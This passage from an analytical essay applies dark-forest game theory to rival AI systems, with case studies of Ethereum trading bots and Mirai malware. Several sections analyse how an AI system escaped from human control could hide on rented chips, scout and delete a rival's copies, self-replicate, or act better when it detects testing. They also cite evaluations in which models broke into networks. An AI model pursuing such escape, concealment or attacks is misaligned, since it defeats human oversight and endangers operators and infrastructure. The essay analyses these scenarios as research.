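Suppose instead that there is one unseen agent, which does nothing unless it sees a strike and then kills the striker with probability p. Against the known aggressor, striking is still better until p reaches about 0.99, because an agent that holds back will almost certainly die anyway. Unseen agents that would act the same way whether or not it struck can't reverse the comparison in this example. The effect of unseen agents on the choice depends on how much a strike would change their behaviour and whether they would deal with the aggressor themselves.

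The result doesn't favour restraint either, and Dam says it isn't a recommendation for any course of action. An agent that leaves its neighbour alone because the neighbour seems harmless is also assuming something about all the agents it hasn't seen.

Collaborating does better than striking or doing neither if unseen agents can attack but not help. Suppose the agent knows that its neighbour will return a collaboration, and that the two together are certain to survive each later step unless someone attacks. Over sixty later steps, collaborating is better than doing neither as long as the chance of interference is at most 0.85, whereas the threshold for a strike stays below 0.5. Over two later steps, the threshold for collaborating is only 0.10, because the benefits take time to build up. These thresholds for collaborating assume the agent knows its neighbour will reciprocate, which an agent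 in Liu's chain of suspicion would not know.

The bound of one half also depends on replies arriving quickly. With helpers included, the threshold for striking the aggressor over six later steps is 0.398 if a reply can land in the first step. It rises to 0.525 if no reply can land before the third, and to 0.768 if none can land before the fifth.

### How exposure can protect a striker

Korhonen and Yu both assume that being seen is bad for the striker. Dam constructs a case, called displacement, in which it helps.

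An agent has a harmless neighbour and faces two unseen hostile agents, which have one attack each and want to destroy as much as they can. The strong one has already found the agent, and its attack has a 99% chance of killing. The weak one's attack has a 10% chance of killing, and it will find the agent only if the agent reveals itself by striking the neighbour.

If our agent does nothing, attacking it is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 to the strong attacker, counting our agent's destruction as 1. That is more than the 0.847 the strong attacker could get elsewhere, so it attacks our agent. If our agent strikes its neighbour, the weak attacker attacks our agent first. That attack will probably fail, but the chance that it succeeds lowers the value of the strong attacker's shot to 0.803, so the strong attacker goes elsewhere. Over seven steps, our agent survives for an average of 4.87 steps if it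 strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

This works because 0.847 lies in the narrow gap between 0.803 and 0.891, and because the strong attacker can anticipate the weak one. Our agent could hardly plan this, because it has found neither attacker. This case shows only that a strike can turn an attacker away without threatening it, so the presence of witnesses is not always a reason against striking.

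### Whether a crowd would keep the peace

Unseen third parties might also change what two neighbours expect of each other. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis warned that first contact could become a Hobbesian trap. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that a larger population of civilizations could help avoid that trap. If we found one civilization nearby, we should infer there are many others we haven't seen. Since we are still here, something may be preventing them from attacking. If both sides reason this way, neither expects an attack or needs to strike first.

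In the two-player model, this lowers the estimated chance that the other side will strike, but how far it should do so is less clear. Any civilization that can wonder why nobody has attacked it must have survived so far, even if most civilizations do not. We have also been sending out radio signals for little more than a century, so most other civilizations could not yet have heard us, let alone responded.

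Whether two civilizations that have just found each other hold back also depends on why they were at peace before. Fear of witnesses should still restrain them, but hiding can no longer protect them from each other.

### Watchers on a computer network

Dam mentions open networks of autonomous agents as another setting for the question, but gives no figures for them. Those who might see an AI system break into a rival's machines include the rival's operators, the company that owns the hardware, a security firm, a government agency or another AI system. The attacker could not be sure it had listed them all, even if it knew every laboratory that could build a serious rival.

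Dam's worst case, in which unseen agents remove the aggressor, help those who hold back and punish those who strike, seems contrived in space but less so on a network, where some people are employed to do roughly this. A system that learned of a coming attack could report it to its operators, who might block the attacker and restore any damage from backups. If it struck back on its own, they might shut it down too. The possibility of help is therefore a serious reason for a system with human operators not to strike first.

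A system that has escaped human control can't count on such help. Defenders who know about it will try to remove it whether or not it attacks a rival, so their hostility gives it little extra reason to hold back. If they don't know about it, a strike could reveal it to them. The target could also be a decoy, since network defenders set up fake vulnerable machines, called honeypots, to catch intruders.

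Distance gives a striker almost no protection on Earth, because a signal can reach any network in well under a second. Any delay before a response comes from the time defenders take to notice the attack, identify the attacker and decide what to do. Automated defences may respond at once, while a human investigation may take months. An attacker may also work through machines that belong to others, so that witnesses see the strike but not who launched it. They might then shut down every system they suspect, including some that were not involved.

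## Whether the argument's conditions hold for AI systems on one planet

Ou's five conditions describe civilizations separated by light-years. Rival AI systems would share one internet, one set of power grids and one human population, so some of the conditions fail and others hold only for certain kinds of system. On Earth, the argument also depends on whether a large system can hide, whether an attack would damage things the attacker needs, and how much a system gives up by staying hidden.

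### Enforcement

An AI system with human operators answers to people who can punish it. It runs on a company's chips, in a building whose power the company can cut, on its own or on a government's orders. Governments can also record where advanced chips go, or require the chips to report their own location.

Imperfect enforcement can be enough to deter a strike. In *Dark Forest Theory*, waiting is better even for an agent whose neighbour is certain to attack, provided an enforcer adds at least q² to a striker's chance of destruction, where q is the probability that a strike succeeds. If strikes succeed seven times in ten, that is 49 percentage points, though 14 points would be enough for an agent that puts the chance of attack at one half. The requirement rises as strikes become more reliable. If they succeed nineteen times in twenty, an agent facing certain attack holds back only if the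 enforcer adds about 90 points.

An enforcer also has to know whom to punish. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a platform for simulated crises, participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to attribute the attack correctly.

The condition holds between governments much as it does in the novel. If two hostile states each ran an AI system against the other, no court or police force would have authority over both.

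The argument might also hold for systems that have escaped human control, and developers' control is already imperfect. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A system that gets out of a test is still far from operating independently, which requires lasting access to chips and electricity.

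### Delay

Slow communication is the condition that most clearly fails, because a message between opposite sides of the Earth and its reply take about a fifth of a second through optical fibre. Two AI systems could deal with each other thousands of times a day, and each would stand to lose future cooperation by attacking.

Whether this prevents attacks depends on what a successful attacker gains. In the earlier example, each side got 3 points when both held back and 1 when both struck, while a side that struck when the other held back got 5. Restraint was better if the next round counted at least half as much as the current one, but in that example no strike destroyed its target.

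Now suppose that a round lasts one day, that a strike destroys the target 70 percent of the time, and that the attacker goes on getting 3 a day once its rival is gone. Restraint is then the better choice if tomorrow counts for at least 77 percent as much as today, which is still a very easy condition to meet. But if the attacker takes over its rival's chips and gets 5 a day from then on, its average payoff on later days is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. That is more than the 3 a day it would get from peace, so striking is the better choice however patient the attacker is. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever a strike has at least a 50 percent chance of success.

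Fast networks also help the attacker aim. Korhonen's interstellar attacker has information that is centuries old, but an attacker on Earth can check its target minutes before striking, and the target may get no warning.

### Intentions

Ordinary software consists of instructions that a person or another program can read, so one system might be able to check what another would do. A trained model's weights, however, are learned rather than written by hand, and nobody can yet predict from them how the model will behave in every situation.

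A rival with a copy of an AI system's weights could still learn far more about it than anyone could about an alien. It could run the model through thousands of staged encounters and count how often it attacks. But the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in a real encounter. Its operators may also change its instructions the next day, or may have handed over different weights from the ones they run.

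A system could also try to prove its goodwill by making a sacrifice. Besides disarmament, Ou suggests gifts of resources and disclosures of technology. Disarmament is less convincing from an AI system than from a fleet of warships, because a system that deletes its attack tools can keep a copy. Giving away chips is better evidence, since a chip can be in only one place. But a hostile system might still give chips away if it expects to seize them back.

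### Growth

AI is advancing quickly and unevenly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber ability, though the gap later narrowed. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months.

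The argument, though, requires growth to be sudden compared with the time it takes to check on a neighbour. Ou derives an upper limit of σ²/c² on the chance that a harmless neighbour becomes a lethal threat in that time. Here σ² is the variance of the neighbour's growth on a logarithmic scale, and c is the logarithm of the factor by which the neighbour would have to exceed its expected capability.

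If a neighbour would be lethal only if it turned out ten times as capable as expected, c is about 2.3. With σ at 0.5, the chance of this is at most 4.7 percent. If the check takes a quarter as long, and surprises in growth are independent from one week to the next, σ² is a quarter as large and the limit falls to 1.2 percent. Unlike a civilization that must wait centuries for news, an AI system that can test or observe its rival every week can shorten the wait.

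Some kinds of growth are also slow enough for rivals to watch. The largest sites in *AI data centers*, a database compiled by the research group Epoch AI, went from empty land to operation in under two years. But a system could grow much faster by renting or hijacking existing chips, and its operators could replace its weights with better ones in an afternoon. A rival who saw only the system's behaviour would see a sudden improvement, even if the new weights had been developed gradually.

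### Whether a strike would succeed

The probability that a strike leaves the target unable to strike back is q. A target with many copies is harder to disable. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all the copies is 60 percent if there are ten, 36 percent if there are twenty, and 8 percent if there are fifty. In the earlier model with a base threat of 0.1, striking is risk-dominant only if q is above 0.45, and sixteen copies are enough to bring q below that.

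The copies' chances of survival may not be independent, however. Copies that run on the same software share its flaws, so one method of attack might work on all of them. One stolen password might also open every machine. A backup on a disconnected disk in a vault protects much better than a hundred copies on one cloud provider's servers.

On the other hand, a backup can't retaliate until somebody restores it. An attacker that disables every running copy at once could use the delay to find the backups or secure its own machines. Human operators would probably restore a system they had lost, but an escaped system would have to arrange its own restoration in advance.

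The best recent evidence on break-ins is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke through the network without human help in all twelve runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all eleven runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

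*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the test network.

Several conditions of the test made it easier than an attack on a rival AI system would be. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls but no security team to watch it or respond. The models had no login credentials, but a setup error gave them more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, roughly like that of an attacker who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to navigate but also fewer ways in. The institute had switched off the models'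 cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public can do with them. The institute regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

Twelve successes out of twelve is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent on this one network, and it does not establish the rate on other networks. The models also did not have to find and delete every copy of something before anyone noticed. The result therefore makes it much more plausible that an attacker could get into a rival's undefended machines, but it leaves open whether the attacker could eliminate the rival.

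Models still often fail on real software and hardware. In one set of tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones, and none in the top "elite" category.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports the view of Dave Chismon, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that AI favours attackers for now because defenders can't yet use it as freely. But software makers were also issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November, Martin reports, the volunteers and companies who maintain Linux had fixed more than a thousand kernel flaws in a single month. The centre's head, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of an unprecedented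 rise in incidents. An AI system defending its own weights might do better or worse than a company defending its network, and q could differ greatly from one pair of rivals to another.

### Scouting a target without being seen

A reader of A. Nobody's essay on war between AGIs objected that the perfect concealment and the perfect attack it describes conflict. An attacker has to intrude into a rival's systems to be sure how they work, and the rival may detect the intrusion. If the attacker guesses instead, the attack may fail because of something the attacker doesn't know about.

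Backups make this worse for the attacker, because it has to scout each one. If scouting a machine carries a 2 percent chance of exposing the attacker, scouting twenty exposes it 33 percent of the time. If it then has a 95 percent chance of destroying the copy on each machine, it scouts undetected and destroys all twenty copies only 24 percent of the time.

The same reader pointed out that destroying offline backups might take physical attacks, which people would notice. A. Nobody replied that people would notice the attack but not its source, since the attacker could work through unwitting people or stage accidents. That is a reasonable answer about hiding the attacker's identity, but the attacker would still lose the advantage of surprise, because a rival whose backups start being destroyed has reason to expect more attacks, whoever is responsible.

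The reader also suggested that a weaker system might attack early and imperfectly to disrupt a stronger rival's preparations. A. Nobody accepted that this could happen if waiting would let the rival get too far ahead to catch, but expected that a failed attack would almost certainly get the attacker destroyed. If a weaker system did attack early, the war would look much less like a silent ambush than the essay suggests.

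### What others can see

Training and running the most capable models takes so much hardware that it would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026 at the largest site it tracks, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle. Colossus 2 followed at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

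Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers found these sites without access to secret intelligence. An AI data centre gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation help distinguish it from a warehouse. Epoch AI then estimates the site's power from the number and size of its cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin was harder to estimate. The researchers first applied the wrong cooling model and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts, then learned that the equipment was of a different type.

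Outside researchers still miss much of the world's working AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of it, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, partly because the database leaves out most older sites. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, but they can still be large. Epoch AI allows roughly 1.74 watts in total for each watt the chips draw, so a 100-megawatt site could hold about 57,000 one-kilowatt chips. A utility company or a government would probably know about such a site even if outside researchers did not.

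Satellite images don't show which models run in a data center. AI companies rent capacity from other companies, often under secret arrangements, so outsiders may not even know which company is using the building. A rival could therefore learn the location and approximate size of a large system's hardware, but little about the system's abilities and nothing about its intentions.

A small copy on rented machines gives off no signs visible from orbit. In experiments by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, language-model agents broke into vulnerable machines and installed working copies of a model there, and a successful copy could repeat the process on a new target. One of the smaller models needed only one A100, a data-centre chip released in 2020. The machine's owner might still notice the bill or the unusual traffic.

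### Damage to a shared habitat

An interstellar attacker loses nothing it needs when it destroys a distant planet, but two AI systems on Earth depend on the same power grids, internet cables and chip factories, and perhaps on the same people to repair them. They might even run in the same building, in which case an attacker that cut the building's power would disable some of its own copies.

In the strike formula, this damage is part of K, what the attacker loses by striking. If the damage is a tenth as bad for the attacker as its own destruction, and q is 0.7, the threshold for striking rises from 30 percent to about 44 percent. If it is half as bad, mutual striking is no longer an equilibrium. Ou's simulation of reasoning civilizations was even more sensitive to the loss from striking. Raising that loss from 0.05 percent to 5 percent of the loss from extinction cut the median share of discoveries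 that ended in a strike by a non-hostile civilization from 36 percent to 1 percent.

The physical means of removing a widely copied system are also very destructive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examined three ways the United States might fight a rogue AI that had spread around the world: detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and building specialised AI programs to hunt it. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that none would be reliable and that the collateral damage could be catastrophic. An AI system that tried either of the first two against a rival would endanger itself too.

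The claim is that a war between AGIs would use up or destroy a negligible amount of resources, not that it would do no environmental, economic or social harm. This could be true if the attacker deletes its rival's weights but leaves the machines running, and the attacker might gain those machines. But such an attack can't reach a disconnected backup, so an attacker may have to choose between damaging resources it needs and leaving some copies of its rival intact.

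### What a hidden system gives up

Hiding in the way Wenger described in Continuations makes it harder for an AI system to get computing power and allies. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a data center like the one at New Carlisle costs about $39 billion. A system that operates openly can raise such sums from investors and customers, and it can have allies who would notice its loss. A hidden system is limited to the chips it can use unnoticed, and may fall behind rivals that are training on a hundred thousand chips.

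By the inequality in the earlier section, hiding is harder to justify when openness is worth more and hiding works less well. In that section's example, hiding was better if a civilization counted its own extinction as a loss of more than 625. If openness is worth 100 to an AI system instead of 10, because it brings customers and computing power, the break-even point rises to 4,375. If the system also fills a huge data centre, so that hiding lowers its chance of discovery only from 100 to 95 percent, the break-even point rises to 35,000.

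A hidden system might keep some of these benefits. It could earn money online under a false name, or rent chips through a company that didn't know who the customer was. A system that operates openly could also conceal only part of its ability, which later sections discuss. A system that humans would delete as soon as they found it couldn't gain customers by operating openly, so it would lose much less by hiding.

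### Where the argument is strongest

The argument is strongest for two systems that have recently escaped human control, each running on a few machines whose owners haven't noticed. Neither can appeal to the authorities openly, sell its services under its own name, or inspect the other's weights. Each is small enough to hide and has so few copies that a strike might destroy them all. Each expects the other to spread quickly if it gains access to more chips. If one finds the other, deleting its rival's files would do little damage to anything the attacker needs.

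An escaped system might not have to attack its rival itself. Either system could send an anonymous tip to the owners of the machines the other is running on and let them remove it. This would take little effort and be hard to trace.

This situation may not last long. As each system spreads, it becomes harder to eliminate and easier to find. Two well-hidden systems may never meet, and a system that finds a rival before being found has little to fear from it for the moment. Hiding is therefore sound advice here in more circumstances than striking is.

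The argument is much weaker for two commercial models in well-known data centres, whose operators have backups, customers and lawyers. Secret military systems of hostile governments are an intermediate case. No authority stands above them, but they would probably need large sites, and their governments can talk to each other.

| Condition | On one planet | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can punish an attacker | Depends | Fails for systems under one government's control; holds between hostile states and perhaps between escaped systems |
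| Communication is slow | Fails | Replies take a fraction of a second, though identifying an attacker may take months |
| Intentions are unverifiable | Mostly holds | Rivals can test a model's behaviour, but nobody can fully interpret trained weights |
| Growth can be sudden | Depends | How often rivals can check on each other, and how quickly one can get more chips or better weights |
| Striking first brings an advantage | Depends | The number and independence of copies, the target's defences, and the risk of detection while scouting |
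| Hiding makes discovery less likely | Depends | Barely holds for a gigawatt data centre; holds for a small copy on rented machines |
| A strike costs the attacker little | Depends | Holds for precise deletion; fails for attacks on power or networks that both sides use |
| Openness brings little benefit | Depends | Fails for systems with customers and investors; holds for systems that humans would delete on sight |

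## Trading bots and malware that already hide from or remove rivals

Researchers have counted hiding and attacks in two populations of competing software: trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain, and malware that spreads between poorly secured machines. Their owners use these programs to get money or processor time, and the programs don't reason about their own survival. The counts can therefore show how hiding and attacks spread when exposure is harmful, but not how an agent would behave if it cared about continuing to exist.

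### How bots exploit a visible trade

Ethereum is a public ledger on which people trade digital tokens. A trade begins as a signed message called a transaction. In the original design, the transaction waits in a public pool, the mempool, until a block producer adds it to the ledger in a batch with others. Anyone can read the pool and can usually get ahead of a waiting transaction by paying a higher fee.

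Suppose a token costs $100, and the price rises by a dollar for every hundred tokens bought and falls by a dollar for every hundred sold. A trader orders 100 tokens and agrees to pay up to $10,200. On its own, the order would move the price from $100 to $101 and cost $10,050. But a bot sees the order and buys 100 tokens first, for $10,050. The trader's purchase now moves the price from $101 to $102 and costs $10,150. The bot then sells its tokens for $10,150, which moves the price back to $101. The bot has gained $100, the same amount the trader has lost. This is called a sandwich attack, and buying ahead of the trader is called front-running.

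Other bots can see the same order, so they bid against one another for the place in front of it. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) modelled these bidding wars. If the winning bot pays $90 in fees, it keeps only $10 of its $100.

*Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (Robinson and Konstantopoulos, 2020) introduced the comparison with Liu's novel. Somebody had accidentally sent tokens worth about $12,000 to a program from which anyone could withdraw them, and they had sat there untouched, in public view, for about eight hours. Robinson wanted to rescue them for their owner, but knew that some bots copy any profitable transaction they see in the pool of pending transactions and substitute their own address. The rescuers therefore split the withdrawal into two transactions, so that the second would appear to do nothing unless a bot also simulated the first. They meant to get both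 into the same block, but the second was delayed to a later one, and someone else took the money within seconds of its reaching the pool.

The tokens were safe until the attempt to move them drew attention to them. An Ethereum trader needs to conceal an intention. The trader's account and its whole history are already on the public ledger.

### Hiding on Ethereum

Robinson and Konstantopoulos advised anyone in their position to find a block producer who would include the transaction without putting it in the pool. Commercial services now offer this to everybody by passing transactions privately to builders, the firms that assemble blocks.

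Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, found that the public pool's share of token swaps fell from 60 percent in mid-2023 to under 20 percent by mid-2026. Private channels carry a smaller share of all transactions, many of which offer a bot nothing to exploit. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, put that share at 31.8 percent in November 2024 and 50.1 percent in February 2025. These figures may be somewhat high, because Heimbach and colleagues found that outages in the same data source had made some public transactions look private.

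The most valuable transactions are especially likely to be hidden. *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (Pahari and Canidio, 2025) examined 15,097 candidate blocks from eight minutes in December 2024. Transactions that only one builder had received paid between 77 and 84 percent of the fees in the winning blocks.

Some traders hid because they had been attacked. Heimbach and colleagues cite a finding by Mancino and Rezzoli that 40 percent of victims of sandwich attacks moved to private channels within 60 days, though some would probably have moved anyway as these channels became more popular. Other traders may never have chosen to hide. *Becoming Immutable* (2025) notes that a user's wallet software usually determines the route a transaction takes, and that MetaMask, a popular wallet, sends transactions through its own Smart Transactions service by default.

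Hiding trades in a private channel fits the hiding inequality from Ou's model, but for a different reason than in the novel. Hiding is worthwhile in the novel because the possible loss is extinction. Traders have much less to lose, but hiding costs them almost nothing. If using the public pool raises a trader's chance of losing $100 by five percentage points, a private channel is worth using as long as it costs less than $5.

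### Auctions that reveal a trade to selected bots

A trader who hides a trade from all bots gives up money the trade could earn from them. A large trade often leaves the price in one market out of line with the price elsewhere, and a bot that trades immediately afterward can profit from the difference without harming the trader. Several services now auction this opportunity. They show the pending trade to bots, reject any bid that involves front-running, and return part of the winning bid to the trader.

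These auctions probably leak information about private transactions. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 sandwich attacks on private Ethereum transactions between July 2023 and June 2026, all by seven bots that appear to belong to one owner. About 63 percent of the transactions the bots targeted, including those in failed attempts, had gone through at least one auction.

One possible leak is through auctions that show approved bots the full transaction and rely on them not to misuse it. Another could arise from two auctions that each partly hide trades, one by revealing only some details and the other by mixing real trades with decoys. When a trader's software sends the same transaction to both, a bot that watches both can match the identifiers, discard the decoys and combine what it has learned. Heimbach and colleagues consider both routes plausible but could not establish which one the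 attacker used.

Even so, hiding worked for most people. In the same three years, 195 bots carried out 1.79 million sandwich attacks on trades in the public pool, and the daily number of attacks dropped sharply as traders left. Attackers of private trades also seem to have known less about their targets. The median attack in the public pool placed its first purchase directly in front of the victim's trade, while the median attack on a private trade placed it 58 transactions ahead. Before fees, 98.9 percent of attacks in the public pool were profitable, compared with 91.9 percent of attacks on private trades.

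Private channels can't protect a trader whose orders are predictable. On Base, a smaller network linked to Ethereum, three accounts made similar purchases about every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot bought ahead of them, apparently without seeing any of the orders in advance. It profited only about half the time and made a total of $206 before fees.

### What happens to exposed trades

Robinson and Konstantopoulos describe a dark forest as a place where detection means certain death. The consequences of detection on Ethereum are much milder, since a trader hit by a sandwich attack pays a somewhat worse price and can trade again a minute later.

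Being seen doesn't always lead to an attack. Ethereum sometimes discards a block after broadcasting it, which makes the private transactions inside it public. Heimbach and colleagues identified 56,730 private swaps exposed this way between January 2024 and June 2026. Bots sandwiched 2,875 of them, or about one in twenty. Many of the others were probably too small to be worth attacking, or had price limits too strict to leave any profit.

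The same accident shows that competition reduces attackers' profits. Some of the exposed trades later reappeared in the public pool, where every bot could see them. Fees took 76 percent of the attackers' gross profit on these trades, and the median attack earned one cent after fees. The other exposed trades were visible only to bots that read discarded blocks. On those, fees took 11 percent of gross profit, and the median attack earned $37.

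A bot would therefore gain a great deal if its rivals disappeared, but it has no way to remove them. It can outbid a rival, but the rival loses only that trade, and its program keeps running on its owner's computer. In the strike formula, q is zero between bots. Their failure to destroy one another is therefore no evidence that competitors able to destroy their rivals would show restraint.

Some dark-forest conditions hold between bots and traders. Moving first brings an obvious advantage, and nobody punishes a front-runner in the public pool. But traders can't strike back, and the bots' attacks aren't meant to stop traders from becoming dangerous later. Neither the chain of suspicion nor the technological explosion helps explain these attacks.

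Solana, another blockchain, passes transactions to a few upcoming block producers instead of a public pool, yet Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million sandwich attacks there, which earned $345 million after fees. From June 2024 onward, several organisations that direct deposits to block producers withdrew them, as punishment, from those they believed were helping attackers. Producers with unusually many attacks went from half of all attacks, while one company still ran a semi-public pool, to 2 percent by the end. But the total rose to about 46,000 attacks a day before settling at around 20,000. The attackers seem to have found other sources of information, and some began splitting their trades between accounts, most likely to avoid detection.

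### Malware that removes other malware

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected cameras, routers and other devices by trying common default passwords. Its operators used these devices as a botnet, a remotely controlled group of machines, to flood websites with traffic and knock them offline. At its peak, Mirai had infected about 600,000 devices.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that once Mirai was inside a device, it deleted its own installation file and gave itself a random name, which made it harder to notice. It also shut down the remote-login services that other malware could have used to get in, and stopped any rival malware already running. The concealment appeared in mid-September 2016, and the aggressive removal of rivals appeared in a sample from September 29. Someone published the source code the next day, so anyone who copied it got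 both features.

Mirai's concealment was only partly effective, because it spread by probing random internet addresses and a design flaw left a recognisable mark on each probe. Researchers monitoring 4.7 million unused addresses recorded 116 billion of these probes in seven months. Sending fewer probes would have made Mirai harder to find but slowed its spread.

Attacking rival malware became standard among Mirai's descendants, but it had less effect than one might expect. Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tracked 39 variants in early 2018 using decoy devices and a large block of unused addresses. Few unclaimed devices remained, and 88.5 percent of new infections were on devices that malware had infected before. This is close to Liu's second axiom, in which competitors keep growing but the supply of something they all need is fixed. But only about 28,000 of the roughly 203,000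 infected devices ever passed from one variant to another.

The first variant to infect a device usually locked the others out. Mirai's descendants generally lost a device when it restarted, which gave rivals a chance to take it, but the previous variant often reinfected it first. On average, a device went 33 hours between infections, but only an hour and a half when the same variant returned, perhaps because its operators had kept a list of working passwords.

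The lock-out was also imperfect. Griffioen found more than one variant at the same time on 8.9 percent of infected devices. Two variants, Masuta and Sora, were not found alongside others, apparently because their developers had fixed a gap in the inherited code. Yet each infected only about 5,000 devices, while Miori, which shared thousands of its devices with rivals, infected 75,000. Two cases are limited evidence, but removing rivals thoroughly was clearly not enough to make a botnet large. Larger botnets also tended to find newly restarted devices sooner, an advantage that did not depend on removing rivals.

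### Strikes on copies and strikes on operators

When one botnet tries to remove another from a camera, it nearly always succeeds, but this eliminates only one copy out of thousands and hardly ever destroys the rival botnet. The removed copy can't retaliate and the attack takes almost no resources, so it is easy to see why programmers include it.

Attacking the servers that give a botnet its orders is a more serious strike. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 484 addresses of Mirai control servers and found that Mirai botnets had attacked 47 of them. They grouped the addresses into 93 clusters by the commands issued, and 26 of those clusters had been attacked at least once. Among trading bots and malware, these attacks come closest to one agent striking another. But a flood of traffic only takes a server offline for a while, and most of Mirai's targets were game servers, telecoms companies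 and other outsiders rather than rivals.

Other operators may have avoided competing with each other. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, followed two later botnets, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months and found that under one percent of their addresses overlapped. The same pattern could appear if each botnet locked the other out of the devices it infected. But Hajime used ten known weaknesses to infect devices and Mozi used fifteen, and they had only four in common, although all had been public for years. Böck and colleagues speculate that the operators chose different weaknesses to avoid competition. If so, the operators had an alternative to hiding from or attacking their rivals, which was to target different devices.

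Avoiding rivals is harder for groups that hijack cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency, because mining can use all of a server's processor time. Two mining programs on one server would each get about half of it, so removing the other roughly doubles a group's income. Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues report in *A Floating Battleground* that a group they call Outlaw uses a script to delete competitors' mining programs along with old versions of its own. Vumetric's *Cryptomining groups fight fiercely for cloud resources* (2022) reports that some groups still avoid rivals by concentrating on different parts of a system.

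Miners are also easy for a server's owner to notice. When Fuentes and colleagues ran a common mining program on a test server, processor use rose from 13 to 100 percent, the monthly cost rose from about $20 to $130, and the server's website became almost unusable.

The miners and Mirai's descendants attack rivals without estimating whether those rivals would have attacked them. A program like Outlaw's script deletes whatever is on its list. Griffioen concludes in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* that Mirai's descendants would have died out if their human operators had not kept starting new infections. The language-model agents that sabotaged each other on a shared server, described in a later section, are a closer parallel to dark-forest reasoning because they chose their actions as they went.

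## Private information about capability as a cause of war

Two groups mining cryptocurrency on the same server could share its processor time instead of deleting each other's programs. Their scripts have no way to propose this, but two AI systems that can exchange messages do. In the dark-forest argument, agents only strike or wait, and never offer to divide what they might fight over.

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), starts from the fact that fighting wastes resources. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree to the same result without fighting. There should therefore be some bargain that both prefer to war, which makes it hard to explain why wars happen. Liu's second axiom, that civilizations grow while matter stays fixed, explains what two civilizations would bargain over, but not why they would fail to agree. Fearon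 raises the same objection to the theory that states fight because no authority stands above them. The lack of an authority means that nobody will stop a war, but it doesn't explain why the two sides don't settle.

### The range of acceptable bargains

Suppose A and B both want a pool of chips, which is worth 1 to each. If they fight, A has a 0.7 chance of winning the whole pool, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and B can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A will accept any share of at least 0.6, and B will accept any share of at least 0.2, so both will accept any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8.

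In general, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB, where p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides' costs of fighting. Its width is the total cost of the war, here 0.2, so some bargain exists whenever fighting costs anything.

This result assumes that the sides can divide the prize, and that neither prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share of the same average value. Chips are easy to divide, since two systems can take turns using them. The second assumption is less safe, because a system whose goal required nearly the whole pool might prefer a 0.7 chance of getting everything to a guaranteed 0.7 share. Fearon doubts that many national leaders have had such preferences, with Hitler as a possible exception, but there is no comparable record for AI systems. The two sides must also know about each other, because nobody can offer a share to a system that hides its existence, though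 hiding may help it avoid attack.

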